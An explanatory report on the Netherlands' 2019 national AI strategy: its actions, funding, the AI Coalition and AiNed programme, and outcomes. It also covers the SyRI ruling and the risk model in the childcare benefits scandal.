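# The Netherlands' 2019 Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence

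## What was the plan, and what did it commit the government to?

The Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence (*Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie*, or SAPAI) was the Netherlands' first national AI strategy. Mona Keijzer, State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, sent it to the House of Representatives, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, on 8 October 2019. The plan, about sixty pages long, described how the cabinet wanted to speed up the development and use of AI in the country while protecting what Dutch policy calls public values, such as privacy, equal treatment, autonomy and a fair trial.

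The plan is a policy agenda without the force of law, and it created no new duties for companies or rights for citizens. Where the cabinet thought it needed legislation, it announced separate bills, such as one on residence rights for essential start-up employees, which it expected to take effect in the summer of 2020. The plan briefly describes where AI was or might be used, then lists what ministries and their partners would do. It contains no scenarios or probabilities.

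Several ministries shared the work. Keijzer signed the covering letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019), also on behalf of seven colleagues at the ministries of justice, social affairs, education and the interior. The ministries of defence, health, agriculture and foreign affairs also had actions to carry out, but Keijzer did not sign on their behalf. Two companion letters went to parliament on the same day, one on AI and human rights and one on safeguards for government data analysis, because the cabinet wanted to cover those subjects at more length than the plan did.

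The Dutch government's *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence* uses the European Commission's definition of AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. The cabinet added that no definition was generally accepted. This broad definition covers search engines, translation software, navigation systems and web shop chatbots, which the cabinet gave as everyday examples. It does not distinguish between programs with human-written rules and those that learn from data.

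### Where the plan came from

Parliament had asked for a similar plan a year earlier. Kees Verhoeven, a member for the governing party D66, moved the motion on 25 September 2018. In *Motie van het lid Verhoeven*, Verhoeven (2018) cited heavy investment in AI by China, the United States, Germany and France, and asked the government to have ministries, knowledge institutions and the "top sectors" (the industries that Dutch innovation policy favours) draw up a multi-year AI programme, with money from the extra innovation budget.

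In November 2018 the employers' federation VNO-NCW and its partners published *AI voor Nederland* ("AI for the Netherlands"), a report on the state of Dutch AI. A public-private AI Task Force then worked with the cabinet on the plan. During the drafting, private parties and knowledge institutions wrote VNO-NCW's position paper *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen* ("Algorithms that work for everyone"). The paper argued that AI strengthens a winner-takes-all pattern in the digital economy, that first movers gain most, and that the Netherlands therefore had to become a significant world player itself.

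The cabinet named the report and the Task Force's paper as important building blocks. In the plan's passage on urgency, every note that cites a source cites *AI voor Nederland*, including the notes to the winner-takes-all argument and to the call for more AI start-ups. The cabinet therefore took much of its diagnosis from organisations whose members stood to gain from the support that followed, though that does not make the diagnosis wrong.

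The European Commission also called on member states to write national AI plans, in the Coordinated Plan on AI it published on 7 December 2018. It wanted public and private parties across Europe to invest at least €20 billion in AI until 2020, and more than €20 billion a year after that. Its own share was €1.5 billion until 2020, and it proposed at least €7 billion in the EU budget for 2021–2027. The Dutch foreign minister sent parliament the government's assessment of the Coordinated Plan in January 2019 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2019).

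By then at least 25 countries already had an AI strategy or had announced one, according to the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the cabinet. The IT trade publication Computable reported that Keijzer promised the Dutch plan for before the summer of 2019 at a conference in Hilversum, but that the yearly update of the government's digital policy then moved it to after the summer.

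### Why the government wanted to hurry

The cabinet thought the country had a good starting position, with fast networks, a digitally skilled population, strong research and a habit of cooperation between the state, companies and universities. It cited a McKinsey study that put the Netherlands above average on every dimension of readiness for AI. But it worried that others were moving faster. If a few winners took most of the market, the country could come to depend on foreign parties, possibly damaging its economic security, autonomy and well-being.

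The government based much of this argument on a fall in the Dutch share of the world's scientific publications on AI, from 4% to less than 2% in recent years. It attributed the fall mainly to other countries having "significantly increased their efforts". The Netherlands had lost ground relative to other countries, but its researchers may still have been publishing more than before. The cabinet gave no source for the figures and did not specify the years they covered.

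A shortage of teachers made the research problem worse. So many students were applying for AI degrees that every university with a bachelor's programme in AI had capped enrolment for 2019–2020, and the universities were struggling to find lecturers and the money to pay them. The cabinet expected demand for AI experts to exceed supply even if the universities solved this.

The cabinet was also concerned about small firms. Large companies were already working with AI, though mostly in plans and pilots. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) often struggled to keep up with new technology at all, and the cabinet wanted many more of them to use AI. It also wanted far more AI start-ups and scale-ups. The 300 or so that existed had trouble paying the salaries AI staff could command. The passages on SMEs give no figure for how many used AI in 2019, so later readers had no baseline.

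### Three tracks, eleven objectives, 105 actions

The plan's main objective is that the Netherlands should be able to profit from the social and economic opportunities of AI and should safeguard the public interests that AI affects, so that both add to prosperity and well-being. The cabinet set out three "tracks" under this objective, with eleven more specific objectives in total. Appendix 1 lists 105 actions, grouped by objective.

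| Track | Objective | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using opportunities | AI helps to solve societal challenges | 9 |
| | Government makes the best use of AI in its public tasks | 14 |
| | AI entrepreneurship gets a stimulus | 13 |
| 2. Creating the right conditions | Research and innovation are of high quality and lead in Europe | 14 |
| | Excellent training for living with AI, and more talent for working with it | 20 |
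| | More usable data for AI | 5 |
| | A leading European position in digital connectivity | 3 |
| 3. Strengthening the foundations | Public values and human rights remain protected | 7 |
| | Everyone can trust the way AI is used | 11 |
| | Markets are open and competitive and protect consumers | 7 |
| | Citizens, businesses and public bodies remain safe | 2 |

The first track rests on the idea that companies decide whether a country leads or follows, and that the state should create conditions, cooperate and be a good customer. A typical action is a competition in which firms propose AI solutions to government problems. The justice and interior ministries had accepted 21 proposals for feasibility studies and would take proposals in 2020 for the second phase, building prototypes.

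The plan's second track covers research, education, data and networks. Under this track, the cabinet expected a proposal by the end of 2019 for a Dutch AI knowledge centre that would lead in Europe. The Dutch AI Coalition, a public-private partnership that started the day the plan came out, was to write the proposal.

The third track covered rights, supervision, competition and security. The cabinet considered much of the necessary legislation to be already in force or on its way, so the track contains few new rules. The interior ministry would, for instance, set up a "transparency lab" where public bodies could exchange knowledge about explaining and accounting for their algorithms.

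The actions vary widely in size and some overlap, so their number is a poor measure of the government's commitment. One of the twenty actions on training is a scheme of more than €200 million for personal learning budgets, open to everyone up to pension age, while another is a course called "AI in a Day". Two actions, one under research and one under training, describe much the same effort to set up field labs with teachers of information technology.

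### What kind of promises these were

Some actions commit a ministry to producing a document by a given date. The defence ministry would publish a vision of AI in 2020, and the health ministry would write to parliament about AI and big data in care at the end of 2019. Anyone can check whether a ministry produced its document, but this doesn't show whether the document had any effect.

Other entries listed money the cabinet had already decided to spend. The education ministry was paying €18 million for a national supercomputer, which served AI research among other things. A regional fund offered €25 million a year until 2022 for projects that bring vocational education closer to the labour market. This fund was general education policy, with AI as one example of why a profession might change.

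Many of the plan's actions commit the government only to studying a question. The WRR would study the effect of AI on public values, and the cabinet would investigate whether supervisory authorities were able to supervise algorithms and where blind spots remained. Such studies are most common in the actions on public values and human rights, where five of the seven are studies or explorations. The other two are the transparency lab and a letter on privacy between citizens, which the Minister for Legal Protection had sent to parliament on 7 June 2019, four months before the plan appeared.

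The plan also includes activities that were going on anyway. The competition authority's digital team was building up expertise on new technologies, and the police and two other government bodies were developing a chatbot. The vaguest of these entries describes many public bodies pursuing policies against poverty and combining their initiatives where they can. It mentions the early detection of poverty but no AI system, and gives no date or responsible ministry.

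The plan made the Chamber of Commerce, the standards institute NEN, the applied research organisation TNO and the AI Coalition, rather than the government, responsible for some of the listed commitments.

Only one of the 105 actions contains what the cabinet called a target, which was that 200 SMEs would be working with innovative applications of information technology, "including AI", by 2020. A firm could count towards the 200 without using any AI. A handful of other actions contain verifiable quantities, such as six start-up liaison officers at foreign posts by 2020, two government experiments with AI in 2019, and five regional workshops for SMEs. These quantities measure what the government and its partners delivered, not whether small firms became more productive, the publication share recovered or citizens were better off.

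### The money

In Appendix 2, the cabinet estimated that the state was already spending about €45 million a year on AI research and innovation. The parts are as follows.

- €15 million through a subsidy scheme of the economics ministry for companies that take part in European technology programmes
- €11 million from the same ministry for TNO, for a top-up on public-private research and for regional development agencies
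- €10 million from the defence ministry for AI-related security research at TNO
- €5 million from other ministries, among them justice, the interior and agriculture
- €4 million through the education ministry and the research council NWO for public-private research

The five amounts add up to €45 million (15 + 11 + 10 + 5 + 4). A one-off payment of €18 million for the supercomputer at SURF, the IT organisation of Dutch education and research, came on top of this. The English edition mistakenly assigns the first €15 million to "ESA" and lists the €45 million total as one of its own components. The Dutch original, *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie*, has "EZK", the abbreviation of the economics ministry, and gives €45 million only as the total.

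The estimate is partly a reconstruction, because the state supported research mainly through broad instruments with no fixed share for AI and learned only afterwards how much had gone to it. The figures for the WBSO, a tax break for research and development that is not among the five items above, show how rough such a reconstruction can be. The number of projects with a term such as "machine learning", "neural networks" or "autonomous" in their description rose from 2,789 in 2014 (1.8% of the total) to 7,491 in 2018 (5.8%). The Dutch government warned in a note that nobody had validated these results, and that a project with such a term did not necessarily develop any AI.

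On the day of publication the ministry used a higher figure. Computable reported that, according to the ministry's explanatory note, the state was investing €64 million in AI in 2019 and aimed to double this public investment. Computable's report does not break the figure down. Adding the supercomputer to the yearly base of €45 million gives €63 million. Adding instead a recent €19 million grant for fundamental research at six universities, which Appendix 2 also mentions, gives exactly €64 million, but this explanation is a guess. Either way, nearly a third of the figure came from one purchase or one grant. Doubling €64 million would bring public investment to €128 million, compared with €90 million if the starting point were €45 million.

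The plan contained very little new money. The only addition to the yearly national budget in Appendix 2 is €10 million for key enabling technologies, a group that includes AI, photonics and quantum technology. The cabinet had decided on this addition in the spring of 2019 and reserved no fixed share of it for AI. For any further money, the cabinet pointed to innovation agendas whose budgets it did not yet know and to an investment fund that two ministers were still examining.

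Members of the governing parties criticised the plan's funding in a committee debate on 12 March 2020, which the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020) reproduces. Verhoeven called it inadequate, saying that too much of the money came from general funds that the government credited to AI afterwards, or from funds that did not exist yet. Dennis Wiersma of the liberal VVD calculated that the AI Coalition's request for €2 billion over seven years, half of it from the state, meant about €145 million a year, while the plan had €45 million. Even doubling the €64 million would have fallen short of the €145 million.

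Keijzer cited a much larger amount, more than €1.1 billion a year, but it covered all key enabling technologies together. It included €567 million from private parties and €165 million from the WBSO, on the assumption that 15% of the scheme went to such technologies. For AI itself, she pointed to the coming investment fund but said she could not anticipate how much it would provide. Mustafa Amhaouch of the Christian Democrats, also a governing party, thought a real jump in scale was impossible within the regular budget.

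Later in 2020, the cabinet added €23.5 million for the AI Coalition for 2020–2024, Computable reported, or less than €5 million a year if spread evenly. In the same update, the cabinet again put its basic funding for 2019 at about €45 million, which is a better guide to yearly state spending than the €64 million.

### How parliament would follow it

The cabinet called the plan an agenda that it would revise every year. It promised no separate report, but would inform Parliament about the actions through the progress report and update of the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, the broad digital policy of June 2018. According to the Dutch government's *Nederland Digitaal*, that strategy was the first time the cabinet had set digital goals for the government as a whole. The national council that accompanied the strategy would also discuss progress on AI. In a debate in June 2019, the cabinet had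 also promised a yearly overview of public investment in key technologies.

Each ministry would monitor and evaluate its own actions by its own methods. This suited actions as varied as a supercomputer and a round of expert meetings, but the plan gave no one the task of judging all 105 actions together. Its governance section includes no common indicators, end date or final evaluation.

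## What became of the research, business and training programmes?

The cabinet left much of the plan's economic part to the Dutch AI Coalition, through which researchers and companies received the largest sum of new money for AI. The money was far less than the coalition had hoped for, and it came later.

### The Dutch AI Coalition

The AI Task Force prepared the coalition. The task force consisted of the employers' federations, the economics ministry, TNO, the team for the digital top sector and four companies: Philips, IBM, Ahold Delhaize and Seedlink. According to Computable, the coalition launched with 65 participants and a target of €2 billion over seven years.

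According to the action agenda of the Nederlandse AI Coalitie (the partnership's Dutch name), members bring in the AI projects and decide what they contain. The coalition itself does not lead projects, but its staff match partners, make sure plans are written and carried out, and lobby for more AI funding. Members meet in working groups, some of which cover a field of application, such as energy or industry. Others cover one of five subjects that matter in every field: talent, research, data sharing, public acceptance, and support for start-ups. These shared groups were meant to keep each field from having to solve the same problems again.

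Membership passed 250 by February 2020 and stood at 350 that July, according to NL Times' *Artificial intelligence the focus of Cabinet's new digital strategy*. By October 2022 it had reached 475, according to *Comparison of AI Strategies in Finland, Sweden and The Netherlands*, a study for TNO by Lazo, Bodea and colleagues (2023). Not all members were equally active. Start-ups found the procedures slow, and many civil society groups lacked the money and technical knowledge to take part. Some regulators and interest groups stayed out to protect their independence.

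The cabinet gave the coalition its €23.5 million in July 2020. The TNO study assigns this grant to 2019–2022 rather than 2020–2024. Keijzer had named the same amount in parliament that March, but for quantum technology. The coalition used its grant to organise itself, set up regional hubs and start a few projects while it waited for larger funds. Seven hubs existed by 2024, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a survey of governments. By then the coalition called itself AIC4NL.

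The coalition set eight success criteria for its first three years, three of which are specific enough to check: ten AI applications built and tested, 400 extra researchers in AI programmes at Dutch institutions, and a European knowledge and innovation centre in the Netherlands. No public account shows whether the coalition met the first two. On the third, Lazo and colleagues found that the Netherlands had chosen a network of regional hubs instead of a single centre of excellence. When Amhaouch asked in March 2020 what had happened to the AI knowledge centre in the cabinet's plan, Keijzer pointed to a European call for such centres, in which several Dutch institutions were taking part.

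### AiNed and the National Growth Fund

AINED was first the name of the informal group that wrote *AI voor Nederland* in 2018. It later became the name of the coalition's investment programme, AiNed, which needed a large sum from the state.

In the March 2020 debate on the plan's funding, Wiersma wanted money immediately. He proposed spending about €20 million of the growth in the national science budget on key technologies, and raising the state's top-up on public-private research in those technologies from 30% to 50%. Keijzer sympathised with the first proposal but had to settle it with the education minister, and she did not have the money for the second. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, she also warned that shifting existing research funds to key technologies would take money from other subjects. Amhaouch preferred to rely on the coming investment fund. Wiersma objected that this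 could take a year or perhaps two. The fund's money reached the first AiNed projects two years later, in March 2022.

The investment fund became the National Growth Fund, which had €20 billion for projects intended to raise long-term economic growth. The economics ministry sent everyone who wanted to apply for AI money to the coalition, so dozens of interests had to fit into one proposal. The coalition's first ideas involved €1 billion from the fund, or €2.1 billion with co-financing.

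The proposal to the fund had twelve parts, from basic research and education to the use of AI in companies. It budgeted €698 million for a first phase and asked the fund for €345.3 million of that. The CPB, the government's economic policy bureau, assessed the proposal in *Analyse voorstel G NGF AINed* (2021). The bureau thought it had too little focus, which made it hard to steer towards social results and created a risk of fragmentation. But the bureau saw a legitimate role for the state in research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI.

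In April 2021 the cabinet awarded AiNed up to €276 million (Government of the Netherlands, *Innovative projects given additional €1.35 billion boost*, 2021). Only €44 million of this was granted outright. Another €44 million was granted on conditions and €188 million was held in reserve, according to a grant letter on TenderNed, the government's procurement site. The Netherlands AI Coalition noted at the time that conditions would follow.

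The amount then shrank twice. In April 2022 the fund's advisory committee (Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds) settled on a total of €204.5 million, releasing €116.5 million of the reserve and leaving €71.5 million unspent. In 2024 AiNed asked for the conditional €44 million, but the committee advised paying only €28.5 million. It was not convinced by the plans for "system breakthrough projects", for which AiNed wanted €15 million, and it also cut €0.5 million from the programme's running costs. The cabinet followed this advice, and €15.5 million went back to the fund, according to the ministers' letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024).

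| Date | Step | Growth Fund money for AiNed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the application | The coalition's first ideas | €1 billion |
| March 2021 | Request for the first phase | €345.3 million |
| April 2021 | Maximum award | €276 million |
| April 2022 | Total after the decision on the reserve | €204.5 million |
| July 2024 | Total after the decision on the conditional money | €189 million |

The last figure is €204.5 million minus the returned €15.5 million. It equals the €189 million of public funding that the OECD reports for AiNed, so the €276 million and the OECD's figure almost certainly describe the same programme before and after the cuts. A third figure, €447 million, is the original €276 million plus partners' planned contributions. The programme kept a little over two-thirds of its maximum award, which is less than a fifth of what the coalition had first hoped for.

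### What AiNed pays for

The Growth Fund required an independent foundation to manage the money and distribute it through existing bodies, mainly the research council NWO and the enterprise agency RVO. AiNed concentrates on health care, energy, transport and the technical industry.

Part of the money goes to ELSA labs, where researchers, companies, public bodies and citizens' groups study the ethical, legal and social aspects of an AI application while they develop it. AiNed also pays for fellowships that bring AI researchers to the Netherlands. According to Computable, its first ten research grants went to risky projects with a foreign partner. Computable also reported that a later round of €50 million included four innovation labs, in which companies and research institutions try to bring AI to market faster, and five "learning communities" that train employees.

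The balance moved towards research. AiNed proposed six projects in which all the companies and institutions along a value chain would work together, for example from energy producers to users. The fund's assessors allowed only one because the method was new and had to be proven first. Most calls for proposals ran through NWO, which selects mainly on scientific quality. Civil society groups may not lead an application for an ELSA lab, so universities do. People involved in the programme told Lazo and colleagues that the result was more fundamental research than intended under a strategy aimed at applications. Some also complained about partners who make promises during the drafting and then "take the money and run".

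No evaluation of AiNed alone appears to exist. The research firm Dialogic began its *Midterm evaluation National Growth Fund* (2026), the first evaluation of the fund as a whole, in March 2026 and expected to finish it that autumn. Beljaarts, as economics minister, had told parliament that it would cover mostly progress and early results because the projects would still be under way. It may therefore show whether AiNed carried out its activities, but probably not whether the Dutch economy gained from them.

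The fund has no permanent successor. According to a study reported in IO+'s *Onderzoek* (2026), this is likely to leave a gap in innovation policy. *Nationale Investeringsinstelling krijgt 6,6 miljard startgeld* (Monterie, 2026) reports that a new national investment institution with about €6.6 billion can start in 2028, and that digitalisation and AI will be one of its four domains.

### How much of the €2 billion arrived?

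The seven years ended in October 2026. Neither the coalition nor the ministry seems to have published a final count, so any total depends on what one includes.

The state was to provide half of the €2 billion. AiNed's €189 million and the coalition's €23.5 million come to €212.5 million, or about a fifth of the state's half. Private money is harder to trace. If partners had added as much to the original award as planned, AiNed and the start-up grant together would have reached about €470 million, less than a quarter of the target. That figure is probably too high, because the award later shrank.

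Adding the full budgets of two other programmes, ROBUST (€87 million) and the education lab NOLAI (€91 million), would bring the total to about €650 million, a third of the target. This is a generous count, because both programmes run into the 2030s and much of their money falls outside the seven years. These sums exclude companies' independent spending on AI. With that included, the country may well have passed €2 billion, but the total would be a poor measure of what the coalition had raised.

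### Research labs

NWO published its AI research agenda, AIREA-NL, in 2019, as the cabinet had said it would. SURF's new national supercomputer, Snellius, went into service in 2021. From the start, an organisation was responsible for each promise, and the supercomputer also had a budget. Monterie (2026) reports in *Ai-supercomputer Groningen boet aan rekenkracht in door oplopende kosten* that a newer AI supercomputer in Groningen will probably be less powerful than planned because component prices are rising.

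The most visible growth in public-private research came from the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a network of labs in which a university and a partner such as Bosch or Ahold Delhaize jointly support a group of PhD researchers for several years. By 2022 it had 31 labs, about 100 partners and more than 160 PhD researchers. The University of Amsterdam and the Free University Amsterdam founded ICAI in 2018, a year before the plan, and it helped write *AI voor Nederland*, so it is better described as a source of the plan than a result of it.

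ICAI later obtained funding for ROBUST, a ten-year programme on making AI accurate, reliable, repeatable, resilient and safe. ROBUST is to add 17 labs and 170 PhD researchers. Lazo and colleagues put its total funding at €87 million, including €25 million from NWO, while the OECD gives €45 million without a breakdown. The OECD's figure may include public money from bodies other than NWO.

### Education and training

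The cabinet also wanted an AI lab for education. The closest result is the National Education Lab AI (NOLAI), which started in 2022 and will run for ten years. At NOLAI, teachers, researchers and companies work on AI tools for primary, secondary and special education. According to the OECD, the lab's funding is €91 million from the Growth Fund, of which the EU's recovery fund reimburses €36 million. This is far more than the plan reserved for AI in schools, but the Growth Fund did not yet exist in 2019.

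The personal learning budget was by far the largest amount among the plan's training actions. It opened in March 2022 under the name STAP and gave people up to €1,000 a year for a course of their choice. The cabinet abolished it from January 2024. Because the courses could be on almost any subject, STAP's total spending would be a poor measure of AI training.

The cabinet expected digital literacy to have a place in the school curriculum by 2021, but the national curriculum institute SLO did not deliver draft learning goals for the subject until 2024.

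The plan also identified a shortage of AI talent, but little was done about one of its causes. Interviewees told Lazo and colleagues that ambitions for more talent were of limited use while universities were capping the number of AI students. In the 2020 debate, Keijzer had promised to look for research on why young scientists left the country, because she did not know whether any existed.

### Business use and research output

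Statistics Netherlands asks firms with ten or more workers whether they use AI. About 13% said they did in 2021, about 14% in 2023 and about 23% in 2024. More than half of firms with 500 or more workers used AI in 2024, compared with fewer than a fifth of those with 10 to 19. The cabinet was already worried about this gap between large and small firms in 2019.

The timing makes it hard to credit the plan for the growth in business use of AI. Use barely moved while ministries were carrying out most of the 105 actions, and rose after chatbots such as ChatGPT had made AI cheap and easy to try. It also rose across the European Union, from 8% of firms in 2023 to more than 13% in 2024. Dutch policy may have helped some firms to start earlier or choose better, but nobody has compared firms that received support with similar firms that did not. Direct state investment in AI companies was small. By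 2023 the public investment company Invest-NL, which had AI among its focus areas, had put €5 million of venture capital into them.

Nobody can make a like-for-like comparison between the 2019 figures for the Dutch share of AI publications and later ones, because the 2019 figures lack a source and years. A new figure from another database could differ simply because that database covers other journals or defines AI differently. The share, whose fall had alarmed the cabinet, would otherwise be the obvious test for research.

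International rankings are a weak measure of what the plan achieved. The Netherlands climbed in several of them between 2017 and 2022, including one by the consultancy Oxford Insights that measures how ready governments are to use AI. Countries score higher on this index if they have a national AI strategy, which Lazo and colleagues consider a major reason why the Netherlands caught up with Finland and Sweden. On their account, the country rose partly because it had published the plan, regardless of the plan's results.

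### Into the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy

The cabinet had promised yearly revisions of the plan, but no separate new edition followed. From 2021 the government dealt with AI within the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, and then in two 2022 documents that built on it. The interior ministry's work agenda for "value-driven digitalisation" covered public values and government, and the economics ministry's Strategy Digital Economy covered business.

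There was a case for this, because AI touches most areas of digital policy and separate plans for AI, data and digital skills would have overlapped. But it became harder to follow what had happened to the 2019 actions. The government now monitors AI through the yearly reports on the Strategy Digital Economy and through indicators that match the EU's digital targets for 2030. These indicators measure the country's digitalisation and do not track the 105 actions.

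Spending also became harder to follow. The OECD attributes this to the merger of AI policy with wider digital policy. A subsidy for the digitalisation of small firms, for example, may pay for AI in one company and an online shop in another. The OECD's own overview gives the funding for most of the Dutch initiatives on data, computing and skills as "not reported". It also lists AiNed's €189 million twice, once under research and business and once under climate, so adding up the amounts would count the programme twice.

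### The comparison with Finland and Sweden

TNO and its Finnish and Swedish counterparts compared the three countries' AI strategies in 2023. For the Dutch part, Lazo and colleagues interviewed nine people who had been directly involved in the strategy, the coalition or AiNed. TNO was also a member of the Task Force that prepared the coalition. The study is therefore a good source on how insiders saw the process but a weaker one on results, which Lazo and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure.

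Most of the nine interviewees could not say what the plan had achieved. They considered it a milestone because it brought the ministries' AI policies together for the first time, but saw it more as a stocktaking of existing projects than as a new agenda. It was also of little use for measuring impact. Some thought it had only been meant as a snapshot, while others felt that a vision and a workable strategy were still missing. Several found the government too passive, yet thought the ministry's €23.5 million had been crucial in keeping the coalition going.

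Finland had moved faster, starting its national AI programme in 2017 with the aim of becoming a leader in applying AI. From 2018 to 2021, its innovation agency ran a €235 million programme for companies, a figure that includes the companies' own contributions. In its own assessment, the agency reported that exports of AI-based solutions by the firms it supported grew two and a half times, to €280 million by the end of 2020. The Finnish researchers saw a remarkable increase in companies' use of AI but did not think it was necessarily a result of national policy.

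Sweden's government published a short policy statement with no budget in 2018, when the main Swedish programme, WASP, was already running. A private foundation backs WASP, which has about €500 million for fifteen years and concentrates on academic research that matters to the country's exporters.

According to the study, funding in the three countries was roughly similar. The Dutch approach differed more in the order of its steps. The Netherlands first sought agreement among ministries, companies, universities and civil society, then wrote a joint proposal, and only then had money to distribute. This brought in small firms and citizens' groups that Finland's more centralised approach had largely left out. Dutch programmes also tend to run longer, often for seven to ten years. But Finland's programme for companies had already ended when AiNed's first projects received their money in March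 2022.

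## Did the government protect public values as the plan said it would?

The third track needed laws and supervisors more than money, and the cabinet thought most of the law already existed. Privacy, equal-treatment and consumer law applied to AI as to everything else. The cabinet also wanted companies and public bodies to try out the voluntary ethics guidelines that a European Commission expert group had published in April 2019. These have seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. The cabinet promised to get as many Dutch organisations as possible into the Commission's trial of the guidelines, but left their application to the market.

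The cabinet also wanted others to be able to check high-impact AI. This meant systems that have legal consequences, greatly affect people or society, or leave little room for a human to step in. An organisation could tell people that it had used AI to help make a decision, show them how to contest the result, publish the model and its source code, or explain the outcome in plain language. The cabinet did not specify which of these would be enough. It would consider new legislation if companies neglected their responsibilities.

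The plan set a stricter standard for the state, requiring any government AI that restricts a fundamental right to have a clear and verifiable legal basis that serves a proportionate purpose, guards against arbitrary use and gives people adequate legal protection. Four months later, a court applied much the same test to a government system.

### The two companion letters

In the letter on human rights, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2019), interior minister Kajsa Ollongren discussed the opportunities and risks of AI for six public values, including the ban on discrimination and the right to a fair trial. She strongly favoured self-regulation through codes of conduct and certification. She thought it too early to judge whether standards and audits worked, let alone to make them compulsory. Her modest new measures were a platform where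 public bodies could coordinate their policies and practical design principles for developers, starting with non-discrimination. Her ministry had also brought out a special issue of the *Donald Duck* comic about AI and fundamental rights.

Ollongren did recognise that a system that classifies people will always put some of them in the wrong category, because it applies findings about groups to individuals. She also cited a TNO survey in which nearly all the government uses of AI were predictive.

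Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, wrote in a letter on data analysis (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2019) that existing law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was not specific enough to limit the risks of algorithms in government. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's reliance on existing law. He did not yet have a bill or a date for one.

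The gap he described was a specific one. Under the GDPR, a public body has to explain the logic of its profiling only to the people whose data it uses, and only if the profiling leads to an automated decision. If a computer merely picks out people for an official to investigate, this duty does not apply. Dekker wanted extra safeguards for all profiling by government, and for analyses of streets or neighbourhoods that use personal data. He proposed that public bodies should

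- tell the public what they analyse, why, and with what kinds of data
- avoid algorithms too complex to explain
- use scientifically sound methods and audit them regularly
- keep records so that a regulator or court can reproduce the result

Dekker also considered letting developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct discrimination. A model that doesn't use ethnicity may still use postcodes, which can be correlated with it, and developers can't easily measure any resulting discrimination without data on ethnicity.

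A large exception let public bodies withhold information that citizens might use to "game the system". Dekker named tax and social security among the interests that could justify this, and the two best-known Dutch cases arose in those fields.

For the time being, the government had only guidelines, the seventeen-page *Richtlijnen voor het toepassen van algoritmes door overheden*, which the cabinet planned to evaluate shortly after the summer of 2020. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020) records that by May 2020 the cabinet expected to have a revised version in early 2021. Public bodies did not have to follow the guidelines, though the cabinet would encourage them to "comply or explain" once the revised version was ready. The cabinet could give no date for legislation, partly because it was waiting for the European Commission's proposals. Members of parliament asked for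 a list of all the intrusive data analyses by central government, but the cabinet did not have one. It also did not know how often outside suppliers were involved in government algorithms.

### SyRI

The members' example in that question was SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a system the government introduced in 2014 to detect fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the labour inspectorate could use it to combine their files on the residents of an area, including data on work, benefits, debts and housing. An agency replaced the names with codes, merged the files and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of people who matched the model and passed them to the labour inspectorate, whose analysts decided which cases deserved a risk report. A report could lead to an investigation but was not proof of fraud. The government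 did not tell people that it had analysed their data.

Privacy groups, the largest trade union federation and several citizens sued the state. They argued that the government used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Govt. use of AI to identify potential welfare fraud violates human rights* (2020). Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, supported them in a brief to the court. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes his warning of "significant potential threats to human rights", especially for the poorest.

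On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor citizens could check how SyRI selected people or whether it discriminated against residents of poor areas. *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM* (Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak, 2020) lists three data protection principles that the legislation failed to meet: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose they were collected for) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

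The lawsuit began in 2018, so the cabinet knew about it when it wrote the plan. Yet the third track, the list of 105 actions and both companion letters all omit SyRI. The state had defended its secrecy by arguing that people would adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. Dekker's exception for "gaming the system" rests on the same argument, so a law with that exception might have met the same objection in court.

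### The childcare benefits scandal

The plan's third track, its actions and the companion letters don't mention the childcare benefits scandal either. The tax authority's benefits office pays this benefit to parents towards the cost of formal childcare, and about 583,000 households received it. For years the office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back from them, often an entire year's benefit because of a small mistake. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

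From 2013 the office used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The model learned from earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It then scored each new application, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so a foreign parent could get a higher score than a Dutch parent in otherwise identical circumstances.

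The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reported in July 2020 that the office had broken privacy law in three ways. It had kept data it no longer needed on Dutch citizens' second nationality, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality in its search for organised fraud. The last two practices were also discriminatory. The state secretary for finance accepted the conclusions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

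In a decision of 25 November 2021, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) imposed a fine, which the trade site Nextens puts at €2.75 million. Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's chair, thought the violations especially serious because citizens cannot choose whether to deal with the government.

The office was still using the model when the plan came out. It stopped in November 2019 only because it needed the staff to deal with a growing number of objections and complaints. In July 2020 management shut the model down for good because it did not comply with the GDPR. The office had never properly described the privacy risks, and did not adopt the required assessment until March 2021.

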